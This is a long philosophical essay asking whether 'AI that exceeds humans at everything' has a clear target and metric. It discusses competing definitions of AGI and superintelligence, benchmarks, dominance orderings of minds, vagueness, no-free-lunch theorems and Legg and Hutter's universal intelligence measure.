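# Does AI that exceeds humans at everything have a clear target and a measure of success?

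## What is general superhuman AI, and what is the objection to it?

General superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans in all, or virtually all, cognitive abilities, including memory, planning, reasoning and the use of language. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that roughly matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, although some definitions require more than a match. Another, superintelligence, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect far above the human level in nearly everything.

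On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The US government adopted the new term before it had a legal definition. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the order gives the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose one.

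A number of philosophers and computer scientists doubt that "general superhuman AI" has a usable meaning. The term refers to AI that exceeds humans in every cognitive respect, but nobody agrees on which respects to include, how to weigh them against each other, or what would count as reaching the goal.

### Four definitions

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This argument relies on only one of the activities the definition covers. It would seem to work just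 as well for a machine that surpassed people at designing machines but not at writing poetry.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the concept familiar in philosophy. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written before 2000, takes the best human brains as the standard instead. A superintelligence in this sense is much smarter than they are in nearly every field, and Bostrom's examples of fields are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, quotes another version that also takes the best current human minds as its standard, and notes that Bostrom concedes it is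 vague.

AI companies mostly speak of AGI. OpenAI's charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web reported on it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming humans means more than matching them, so AGI in this sense is already partway to general superhuman AI, at least for paid work. OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves out the reference to work and describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), still gives AGI as the mission and adds "truly general AI" as a goal, but defines neither term.

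Google DeepMind's wording is more modest. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". That post introduced a technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which uses a much higher bar. It considers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. All four people who wrote the post also co-wrote the paper.

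### What the definitions leave open

Applying one of these definitions to an actual system requires deciding which abilities count, which humans to compare the system with, and by how much it must outperform them.

| Source | Which abilities | Compared with whom | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | Far surpasses |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | Greatly exceeds |
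| Bostrom's earlier paper | Practically every field | The best human brains | Much smarter |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans | Outperforms |
| Dragan and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Humans | At least equal |
| Shah and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | 99th percentile or above |

The list of abilities has changed with the technology. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Most of the field later dropped the physical tasks. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, robotics had lagged behind computing, and researchers narrowed AGI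 first to what a person can do at a computer and then, in some versions, to the economically valuable part of that. There may be good reasons to leave out physical tasks, but it is odd to measure progress against a list that people shorten when an item proves hard.

Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work also depends on how we count the work, which could be by wages paid, hours spent or number of occupations. A system that surpassed every programmer but no nurse would do well on some of these counts and badly on others. "All" avoids this problem, because a system that outperforms humans at every task does so however the tasks are divided. But "all" is a far harder standard to meet, and every definition in the table except Good's sets a lower one.

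Whether an AI system "exceeds humans" depends on which humans the speaker has in mind. The word "humans", which appears in three rows of the table, does not specify the comparison group. Suppose that a typical adult can solve 20 of 100 problems in some field, the best living specialist can solve 70, and a team of specialists with time to confer can solve 90. An AI system that solves 80 exceeds the adult and the specialist but not the team.

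Good's standard requires a machine to surpass every person at every activity, so it must beat the chess champion at chess and the leading topologist at topology. No individual human comes close to meeting it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) explicitly compares AI with well-educated individuals rather than with a superhuman aggregate of what all of them know and can do. Bostrom's 2014 book, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes a still higher level, which he calls strong superintelligence. A machine attains it by first reaching a human baseline, later equalling the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and then continuing to improve.

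The most careful scheme, by a small margin, is in *Superintelligent* (2016) by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which grades performance within a single domain. A par-human system does about as well as most people. A weakly superhuman one beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats all humans by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs so well that improvement is impossible. Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain.

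Yudkowsky's clause about optimality covers games like tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw, so no machine can do better than a careful human. Without the clause, "better than humans at everything" would describe something impossible. It is harder to find a unit for the margin. In chess, "greatly exceeds" can mean a win rate, but there is no accepted unit for general wisdom or social skills, both of which are on Bostrom's list.

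### Target, metric and threshold

The complaint that a goal is unclear is different from the complaint that its measure is bad, though the two are easily confused. A target is the state of affairs a developer is trying to bring about. A metric is a measurable quantity that should show how close the developer is to the target. A threshold is the value of the metric at which the target counts as reached.

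Suppose a man is learning Spanish so he can talk to his wife's parents at dinner. His target is clear, since everyone at the table will know whether he can follow a story and respond to it. His metric is the number of words he has learned according to a phone app, and his threshold is 3,000. The metric is poor because the app shows him written words one at a time and his father-in-law talks fast, so he may pass 3,000 and still understand almost nothing. But because the target is clear, he will find this out at dinner and can look for a better metric.

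Critics of general superhuman AI claim that its metrics are poor and that it also has no event like the dinner, where everyone could see whether the goal had been met and correct the metrics accordingly.

AI researchers usually compare systems by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News likens benchmarks to student exams. One example is ARC-AGI, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019. The system sees a few example grids of coloured squares, and must work out the pattern and produce a new grid that completes it.

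A benchmark score shows whether a system exceeds people only when it is compared with a human baseline, the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. The baselines that the definitions depend on are often missing. The 99th-percentile bar that Shah and colleagues adopt comes from a scheme of AGI levels that Meredith Ringel Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. Scientific American reports that Morris and her colleagues did not specify which tasks to use or how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, and gave no way to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Morris called the choice of tasks an active area of research. The 99th-percentile threshold therefore applies to a metric that others still have to build.

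Even a benchmark with a sound human baseline may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Chollet intended ARC-AGI to test flexible reasoning and the ability to learn new skills. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, told Science News that the benchmark might only test whether a model can recognise images, since earlier language models solved similar puzzles with high accuracy when given text descriptions of the grids. If he is right, a jump in the score could reflect better image recognition rather than better reasoning.

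A similar worry applies to exams written for people. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, because in people the tested and untested abilities tend to go together. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned in Scientific American that a machine with the same score may lack the untested ones.

### The objection in four steps

With an attribute meaning one ability on the list, such as memory or planning, the objection runs as follows.

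1. An engineering aim needs a state of affairs that would count as success.
2. "Better than humans in every attribute" has no agreed list of attributes, no agreed weighting and no agreed comparison group.
3. Developers therefore optimise for other, more specific things.
4. So the aim of general superhuman AI is either ill-formed or idle.

In support of step 1, Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer at the chipmaker AMD, told Science News that there is no roadmap for reaching a goal this poorly defined and no reliable way to identify it. For step 2, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single score for general intelligence would be arbitrary, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), denies that general intelligence exists. Step 3 has some support in company practice, since Science News reports that OpenAI and other firms use particular test results to guide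 how they develop their models.

The conclusion contains two separate objections, that the aim is ill-formed and that it is idle. An aim is ill-formed if there is no fact about whether a given system has achieved it, in which case forecasters who predict when it will be achieved are not predicting a definite event. An aim is idle if it makes no difference to what anyone builds, so a company could remove it from its charter and still train the same model.

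Steps 1 and 2 support the charge that the aim is ill-formed, and step 3 supports the charge that it is idle. A reply can defeat one charge without answering the other. Developers might still ignore a perfect list of abilities, complete with weights and a comparison group. And a developer might sincerely aim at everything, and arrange all its work accordingly, without being able to say what success would be. The "therefore" in step 3 is also weaker than it looks. Developers may pursue specific abilities because customers pay for them, and then the aim would be idle even if it were perfectly defined.

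The main replies deny different steps:

- Some defenders deny step 1, on the ground that engineers can work towards something they recognise only roughly and sharpen the description as they go.
- *A Definition of AGI* denies step 2 for human-level AI, by supplying a large collection of well-scoped tasks that test specific cognitive abilities.
- Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, denies that step 2's weighting is necessary, because a system that completes every task another system completes, and more besides, ranks higher without any weights.
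- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that AGI has "no clear finish line" but denies that superintelligence is equally vague, since that term requires vast superiority at virtually all tasks.
- Those who appeal to generality also deny step 2, because they take the aim to be a single capacity to learn whatever comes up, which needs no list.
- Altman contradicts step 3 when he presents "truly general AI" as what OpenAI is working to provide.
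- Researchers who track overall progress accept much of step 3 and deny that step 4 follows, because scores on many different tests rise together and work on specific abilities may therefore advance the general one.
- On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* resists step 4 with a comparison: a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry, and a machine could likewise do harm before anyone had defined its intelligence.

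## Can minds be ranked on a single scale?

People often talk as if every mind had a place on one line, with worms near the bottom and frogs, cats and humans progressively higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence. If the model were right, the weighting problem in step 2 of the objection would disappear, because "smarter than humans" would mean higher on the line.

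The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay published in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017. He objects to graphs like the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which puts a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end, as though intelligence were loudness in decibels. Kelly compares this to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top. Bacteria and cockroaches are not on a lower rung, because they have been reproducing successfully for as long as our ancestors have. He argues that there is no ladder of intelligence either, because a mind is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and short-term memory, and the mixture varies between individuals and species.

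Kelly considers eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. If intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to rank them, but he says we have no scientific evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human can do. A post in The New Atlantis sided with Kelly, saying that whether a dog, a crow or a chimp is more intelligent is "not really a meaningful question". Kelly likewise concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" when applied to machines.

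But Kelly also predicts that although AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions, "no one entity will do all we do better". This is hard to reconcile with his charge of meaninglessness, because to make the prediction he must understand what it would mean for a machine to do everything better than we do. His squirrel example also assumes we can compare a squirrel's memory for places with our own, so he accepts comparisons within a single dimension. His essay therefore makes both a claim about meaning and a forecast, and they need different evidence.

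### "Human level" as a standard

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a fuller case in a February 2026 preprint. They point out that people who expect intelligence to grow exponentially rely on the linear model, since a growth curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. They also criticise "human-level intelligence" as a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard.

The standard shifts because people revise it when machines reach it. Mastery of chess once looked like a summit of human intellect, but after computers achieved it, people decided it wasn't enough. People also disagree about whether current systems meet the standard. The day before the preprint appeared, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew attention to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues say they do. This complaint seems to me the weakest of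 the three, because a standard can change over time and still be clear at any moment, like the world record for the mile.

Vagueness is the charge that matters most for the weighting problem. Suppose we sort all cognitive work into types of task, give each type a weight, measure how well a system does on each, and combine the results into one number. We might also add a rule that a very bad result on an important type drags the total down. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that any such model would be arbitrary. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives "a very different result."

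Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human standard unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. We learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, and our working memory is tiny. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", so why aren't apes the standard? The two philosophers prefer a definition that doesn't mention humans, on which a system has general intelligence if it can use information to reach a broad variety of goals across a broad variety of environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and humans fail in most of them. We can't detect electrical fields in water, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

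The weights would matter less if one real capacity lay behind performance on every kind of task, because we could then measure that capacity instead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. They also reject IQ as a measure of general capacity in machines, for much the same reason that Mitchell warns about the bar exam. Whether AI systems that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on others is a separate, statistical question.

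### Ranking without weights

Suppose we score a human and two AI systems from 0 to 10 on memory, planning and social understanding. The human scores 5 on each. System A scores 9, 9 and 3, and system B scores 7, 8 and 6.

| | Memory | Planning | Social understanding | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
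| System A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 3 |
| System B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 |

With equal weights, A beats the human by 7 to 5. If social understanding gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two get 0.1 each, the human beats A by 5 to 4.2. If *w* is the weight on social understanding and the weights add up to 1, A's total is 9 − 6*w*, so A is ahead only when *w* is below two thirds. The scores don't determine what *w* should be, as with Model X and Model Y.

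System B, by contrast, scores higher than the human on every attribute, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. This is called dominance. B's total is a weighted average of 7, 8 and 6, so it can never fall below 6, while the human's total is always 5. B also ranks higher if we judge each mind by its lowest score alone, or by any other rule that gives a higher total to a mind that does better at everything.

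Dominance gives a partial ordering of minds, in which some pairs have a rank and others don't. A and B tie under equal weights, but neither dominates the other, because A is better at memory and planning and B is better at social understanding. B is still better than the human at everything on the list, even if Kelly is right that there is no correct order for his eight animals, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that every total is arbitrary. The objection to a single scale therefore does not by itself refute "better at everything".

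The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly with a baseball example in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on Princeton's CITP Blog. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and telling balls from strikes. Every major-league centre fielder is "vastly better" at it than Felten because they all beat him easily at each skill. Some definitions in the AI literature also compare abilities one by one. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark defines AGI as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans, so the tasks don't need to be weighted against each other.

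The machine also doesn't have to think as we do to be compared with us. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that several established approaches allow an AI to be radically non-human and still compare it with people on dimensions such as planning, learning or scientific ability.

If we give up the single scale, dominance can still show that B is better than the human, but we can no longer say that B is twice as intelligent or extrapolate a curve. We also lose the single moment when machines overtake us. Felten expects them to surpass us gradually, in more and more dimensions.

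### How finely to divide the list

The example simplifies the problem by assuming that there are three attributes and that each has a score. The first reader to comment on Felten's post noted that we pretty much know the component skills of playing centre field and can measure them objectively, but asked whether we can say the same of intelligence.

Suppose B's score of 7 for memory is an average of 9 for digits, 9 for faces, 8 for melodies and 2 for what somebody said in a conversation last week, while the human scores 5 on all four. B dominates the human on the list of three attributes. Neither mind changes if we list the four kinds of memory separately, but B no longer dominates, because the human is better at remembering conversations. The 7 was already a weighted total, because we chose to count the four kinds of memory equally.

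A defender of "better at everything" must choose between broad and narrow attributes, and both cause problems. Broad attributes, like memory or social understanding, each need a scale that weights their parts, so the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise for intelligence applies to every attribute. Attributes narrow enough to need no weighting would be so numerous that humans would probably be better at some of them. If the attributes are divided finely enough, dominance becomes impossible. For example, if Maria is asked to name the first song that comes into her head, she will predict her answer better than any machine that lacks access to her brain. Most people would say that this isn't a cognitive ability in the relevant sense, but they would then need to explain what is.

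Strict dominance is too demanding even for the comparisons we find easy. Humans don't dominate pocket calculators, or squirrels, which are better at remembering where acorns are. If "smarter" required winning on every narrow attribute, hardly anything would be smarter than anything else.

In baseball, the game determines which skills matter. We could choose the skills that matter for intelligence in a similar way, by naming a job for it to do. The blogger Kaura does this in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly that is mainly about the dangers of AI. Kaura counts only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world more powerfully than people can. An AI that could outmanoeuvre us would be no safer if it were bad at remembering acorns. This is a good answer to someone who finds Kelly's essay reassuring, but it helps less in defining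 "general superhuman AI", because a machine could beat us on Kaura's list and still write worse poems. Kaura also concedes that we don't know very well which skills belong on the list.

Most definitions soften the requirement in another way. Bostrom asks for superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", which allows a few losses, but we again have to weight abilities to decide which losses are small enough to ignore. Suppose a system beats humans at 99 of 100 listed abilities, and the remaining one is learning a new job from a few weeks of practice. Many people would say that the system was missing something central, even though 99 of 100 sounds like "virtually all". And if we divide that ability into 50 parts and the system loses on each, it wins on 99 of 149, or about 66%. "Of interest" also requires a judgement about whose interests count.

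Philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. One participant in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* objects to colleagues who hold that a system that sets no goals of its own, such as an oracle that only answers questions, can be generally intelligent. Someone who puts autonomy on the list will rank such a system lower than someone who leaves it off, even if they agree about everything it can do.

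### Vague or incoherent?

None of this makes the phrase "general superhuman AI" incoherent. A description is incoherent if nothing could satisfy it, like "the largest whole number", and vague if some cases neither clearly satisfy it nor clearly fail to. "Bald" is vague because no exact number of hairs separates bald men from other men, but bald men exist and we can usually recognise them.

Vagueness is also very common. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026), a post about a different question, Schwitzgebel writes that nearly every property with a complex physical or functional basis allows borderline cases. His examples include baldness, greenness, happiness and whether a country is a democracy. People can still try to turn a dictatorship into a democracy, so vagueness alone doesn't make a goal meaningless.

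Philosophers have a standard way to explain how a vague word can have clear cases. Consider all the reasonable ways of making the word precise. We could draw the line for baldness at 1,000 hairs, or at 5,000, or at 20,000. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw it, so he is a clear case. A man with 100,000 hairs is clearly not bald. A man with 3,000 is bald on some of the reasonable lines and not on others, so he is a borderline case, and it is a mistake to insist that there must be a hidden fact about him. (This approach is called supervaluationism.)

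The same method works for "more intelligent than humans overall", which we can make precise by choosing a list of attributes and a rule for combining them. In the example, B is ahead of the human on every weighting of the three attributes, so it is a clear case for that list. A may also be a clear case, even though it doesn't dominate. Suppose we agree that no reasonable weighting gives social understanding more than half of the total weight. Then A's total is at least 6 on every reasonable weighting, and it beats the human on all of them. Someone who thinks that a serious deficit can't be made up for elsewhere will judge A by its lowest score and reject this conclusion. That disagreement is about which rules are reasonable, which is a narrower question than whether the phrase means anything.

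This also explains why it is natural to say that humans are more intelligent than squirrels. Squirrels are better at storing and finding acorns, but only a very unusual set of weights would count that skill above language, mathematics and planning a year ahead.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reason this way themselves. They allow that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared to us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also quote Bostrom's claim, in his 2014 book, that the best AI of the time was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Both claims rank AI against humans without depending on a particular metric. If AI can be clearly below the human level, there seems to be no reason in principle why it can't be clearly above it.

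It also shows the limit of the argument from Model X and Model Y, which establishes that the number 3.56 is arbitrary but not that the ranking is. Showing that the ranking is arbitrary too would require a plausible Model Y that reverses the order of the human and the machine. Such a model may well exist for a system like A, but would be hard to find for a system that wins by a wide margin on nearly everything and loses only on trivial tasks.

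An aim with both clear and borderline cases is only partly ill-formed. For some uneven systems, there would be no fact about whether they had achieved general superhuman AI, and people could argue about them indefinitely. Other systems would meet the aim so clearly that nobody could reasonably disagree. Whether anyone can build such a system is an empirical question.

### Will humans keep some advantages?

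Kelly expects that no system will beat us at everything, because designs involve trade-offs. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he writes, and a mind that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, won't do any of it very well. The writer Erik Hoel supported him in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*, calling Kelly's objections sensible and tracing most of them to an evolutionary way of thinking about intelligence. The general principle also has scientific backing in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018), which describes trade-offs as fundamental to all systems, including artificial machines.

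But a trade-off between abilities doesn't show that humans must be ahead somewhere. Suppose no system can score more than 21 points in total across the three attributes in the table. Systems A and B both have 21, so neither can improve at one attribute without getting worse at another. The human has 15, and B still dominates the human. Trade-offs protect human advantages only if humans are already close to the limit.

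Kelly does raise that possibility. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asks, though he gives no positive evidence that we are. Kaura gives several reasons to doubt it, most of them biological:

- A bigger brain uses more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal of an animal that walks upright.
- Smaller and more densely packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but ours are already near the size at which they begin to misfire at random.
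- Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, which limits how large a brain can usefully become.
- Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing in small social groups, and Kaura thinks that some of our reasoning abilities suffered for it.

An engineer who builds a machine out of silicon doesn't face these constraints, though there are others. Kaura also disputes Hoel's picture of mental abilities as sliders, where pushing one up usually pulls others down. In most people, abilities go together, and the lopsided profiles that Hoel mentions appear only at the extremes. A machine might also switch between styles of thinking to suit the task, so a trade-off that is permanent for us would be temporary for it. Kaura admits that we don't know how high the limits for machines are.

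Kelly also argues from history that, after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat an individual human at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything he or she does. The comparison is fair for forklifts and lathes but weaker for software, because one program can call on another. If a language model passes its chess positions to a chess engine and its sums to a calculator, it is unclear whether to count them as one machine or a class of machines. Felten thought it an open question whether machine intelligence would remain a bundle of separate capabilities or merge into one.

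Chilson and Schwitzgebel base their forecast on the uneven abilities of existing AI. They take the idea of a "savant system" from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who applies the term in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) to systems that far exceed us in some ways and have significant deficits in others. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that people have used the word "savant" to stereotype autistic people.) Schneider's main examples are chatbots built on large language models. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds and have done better than most people on standardised exams, but they fabricate answers and tend to agree with whatever the user believes.

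Schneider argues that such a system may never pass through a stage of being like us. To match the abilities of a normal human, which she calls "strict AGI", its designers would have to reduce its best abilities as well as improve its worst, and nobody has a reason to do that. In the example, a system could go from scores of 9, 9 and 3 to scores of 9, 9 and 6 without ever being near 5, 5 and 5. People waiting for human-level AI as a warning that superintelligence is next might wait too long. She leaves open whether AI will become superintelligent. It might always lag behind us in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, or some future hybrid system might outpace us in everything.

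Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more definite, saying that "hyperintelligence" is much likelier than a general superintelligence. Schneider's term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligence, so they presumably mean the savant kind. They argue that AI has a fundamentally different architecture from ours, and that its data and its makers' ability to optimise it are limited. As long as the architectures differ, they expect that we "will likely continue to have some patterns of strength" where we outperform machines. They note that AI systems have difficulty with interpreting everyday visual scenes reliably and with manual dexterity, though definitions that leave out physical tasks would exclude dexterity.

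Chilson and Schwitzgebel's most detailed evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Researchers can make these programs mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no human would notice. According to a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, the program is responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, rather than making random errors. A system that works so differently will make different mistakes than people do, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare its failures to our susceptibility to optical illusions. They conclude that a bizarre mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

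That seems right about general intelligence, but the same mistake would count heavily against a claim of strict dominance. If recognising doctored pictures is one of the tasks, one reliable failure there is enough to disprove "better at everything", however well the AI does on the other tasks.

The argument from architecture helps predict where a machine will make errors more than it supports the claim that humans will always do better at some tasks. A pocket calculator is nothing like a brain, yet people have no advantage left in long division. If the list of tasks is detailed enough to include every oddity of human perception and social life, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are probably right that humans will remain better at some of them for a long time. On a short list of broad abilities, a machine could have many small weaknesses and still beat humans on every item, just as people are fooled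 by optical illusions and still see better than moles.

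## Can any system be fully general, and does the aim require it?

Somebody has to choose what goes on a list of abilities. One way to avoid the choice is to include everything. A fully general system would then be one that does well at every possible problem. Several results in mathematics and computer science concern whether such a system could exist, and most show that it couldn't. Some critics of AGI conclude from these results that the aim itself is confused.

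### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a "no free lunch" theorem for search and optimisation, showing that every method does equally well on average across all possible problems. Earlier theorems of the same kind cover learning from examples and are easier to illustrate.

Suppose every day is either dry or wet, and a forecaster sees two days of weather and predicts the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. Nora always predicts the same weather as the day before, and Tom always predicts a change.

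| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Nora ("same again") | Tom ("a change") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |
| Wet | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Wet | Dry | Wet | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Right | Wrong |

Each of them is right four times out of eight. A cleverer rule would get the same score, even one from a meteorologist with a supercomputer. Whatever happened on the first two days, the third is dry in one sequence and wet in another, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other.

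This depends on counting all eight sequences equally, but real weather tends to persist. Suppose three dry days in a row happen a quarter of the time, three wet days happen another quarter, and the other six sequences share the remaining half equally. Then Nora is right two thirds of the time and Tom one third.

Wolpert later warned in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorems "in no sense" advocate equal weights. They have strong implications only for someone who believes that all problems are equally likely. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) calls that assumption "unmotivated" but keeps a weaker conclusion. Any method that learns from data alone needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others, as Nora expects weather to persist. The method will do badly where its bias is wrong.

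Most possible problems have no pattern, so an average that weights them all equally is mostly an average over noise, where there is nothing to learn. A formula in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that if we write down a long string of 0s and 1s by tossing a coin, the chance that any program at least 11 bits shorter than the string could print it is at most 1 in 1,024. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that taking equal weighting seriously would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience.

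The theorem implies that no machine can match humans on every logically possible task and beat them on some. If a machine did at least as well as Nora on all eight sequences and better on one, its average would be higher than hers, which is impossible. So any machine that ever disagrees with her must do worse than her on at least one sequence. A version of the theorem in a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David doesn't need equal weights. It shows that for every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly even though another learner does perfectly. But the tasks a machine must lose include absurd ones, such as forecasting weather that happens to match whatever a person guesses.

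### Giving more weight to simple problems

If equal weights cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to use unequal ones. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this in what is still the best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind.) They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

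Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. It could be a program, an animal or a person pushing buttons, since only its actions matter.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Chance is allowed, as long as a program can calculate the odds.
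- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of program halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its results.

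The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 but continues with 58. We ignore it because it is needlessly complicated, and 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry the most weight. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

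Legg and Hutter argue that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't make universal intelligence impossible, because it assumes equal weights for all environments and they use unequal ones. They couldn't use equal weights, because E contains infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total unless they are all zero. They allow that somebody might prove a more general theorem of this kind that limits every computable agent, though they knew of none.

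The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments, even though it plays chess terribly.

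Under this definition, "more intelligent than humans" would mean having a higher Υ, and there would be no list of abilities to argue about. But nobody can calculate Υ, because it depends on K, which nobody can calculate. To find the shortest program that produces something, we would have to run all the short programs and see which ones produce it, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this as the main drawback and suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts running time.

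The score's uncomputability is a defect in the metric rather than the target. The number of ants alive at noon today is definite, even though nobody can count them. An uncomputable score could be just as definite, provided its formula specified a single number.

### Which computer?

The formula gives a single number only after we choose a programming language, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language. In the theory, the language is set by a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter think the choice matters little. If we switch machines, we can add a translator to the front of each program, so no complexity rises by more than the translator's length, which they expect to be small for any reasonable machine.

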